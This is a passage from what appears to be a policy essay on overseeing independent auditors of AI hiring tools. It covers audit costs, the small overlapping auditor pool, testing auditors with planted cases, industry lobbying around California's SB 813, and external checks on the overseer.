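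Audits would also cost the audited companies money. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study which found that listed US companies spent an average of $2.2 million each complying with the financial reporting rules introduced after Enron. A start-up with one hiring product could not pay anything like that. An audit with a narrow question, such as whether the product breaks a specific discrimination law, would cost much less than an open-ended review of its ethics. Kalkar and colleagues' risk-based list of uses would exempt most products from audits.

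Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified auditors that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies and the evaluators those companies hire. Many of these auditors know one another and think about AI risks in similar ways, which raises the chance that they will all miss the same fault. Bias audits may be easier to staff in one respect, because an impact ratio is simple arithmetic. But they also need people who know employment law, the job in question and the communities affected, and AI companies employ few such people.

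An overseer could test auditors' competence by slipping planted cases into their ordinary work without telling them which ones were planted, adapting a practice that Kalkar and colleagues borrow from forensic science. One case might be the records of an invented employer with a gap that affects only Black women. An auditor who catches such gaps half the time would catch all of five planted ones only about 3% of the time. This would come closer to the back-checks in Gujarat than anything bias auditing now has, since the overseer would know the right answer. Planting cases is also easier under a pooled fund, because the body that assigns real cases can add false ones. Planted records can't test how well an auditor interviews staff or resists pressure from a client.

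The overseer may come to serve the industry, or the politicians who control its budget. California's SB 813 requires working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. The agency need consult civil society and labour groups only "as appropriate", so no specialist in discrimination is guaranteed a seat. Industry groups also influence what the overseer may do. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed a planned state commission on AI standards and the state's power to develop minimum standards. BSA still called a state framework for IVOs premature. Its objection has some force because evaluation methods are immature, but California has given itself until 2028 to write the criteria.

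Political control is harder to avoid. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the designation body might sit outside government, where changes of administration, budget cuts and public salary limits would affect it less. They point to ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. But a private body is harder for voters to correct, and companies can lobby it too. Having a regulator approve the body's budget, as at the PCAOB, makes it more accountable but also lets the regulator withhold its funding.

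A more practical safeguard is to have a second public body check the overseer's work, as happened in New York. The state comptroller, who answers to different voters, found problems that the city department enforcing the hiring law had missed. Legislators could give such a body the power to repeat a sample of the overseer's work each year. They could also protect researchers who test products without registering with anyone, since those researchers don't need the overseer's approval to show that it has missed something.
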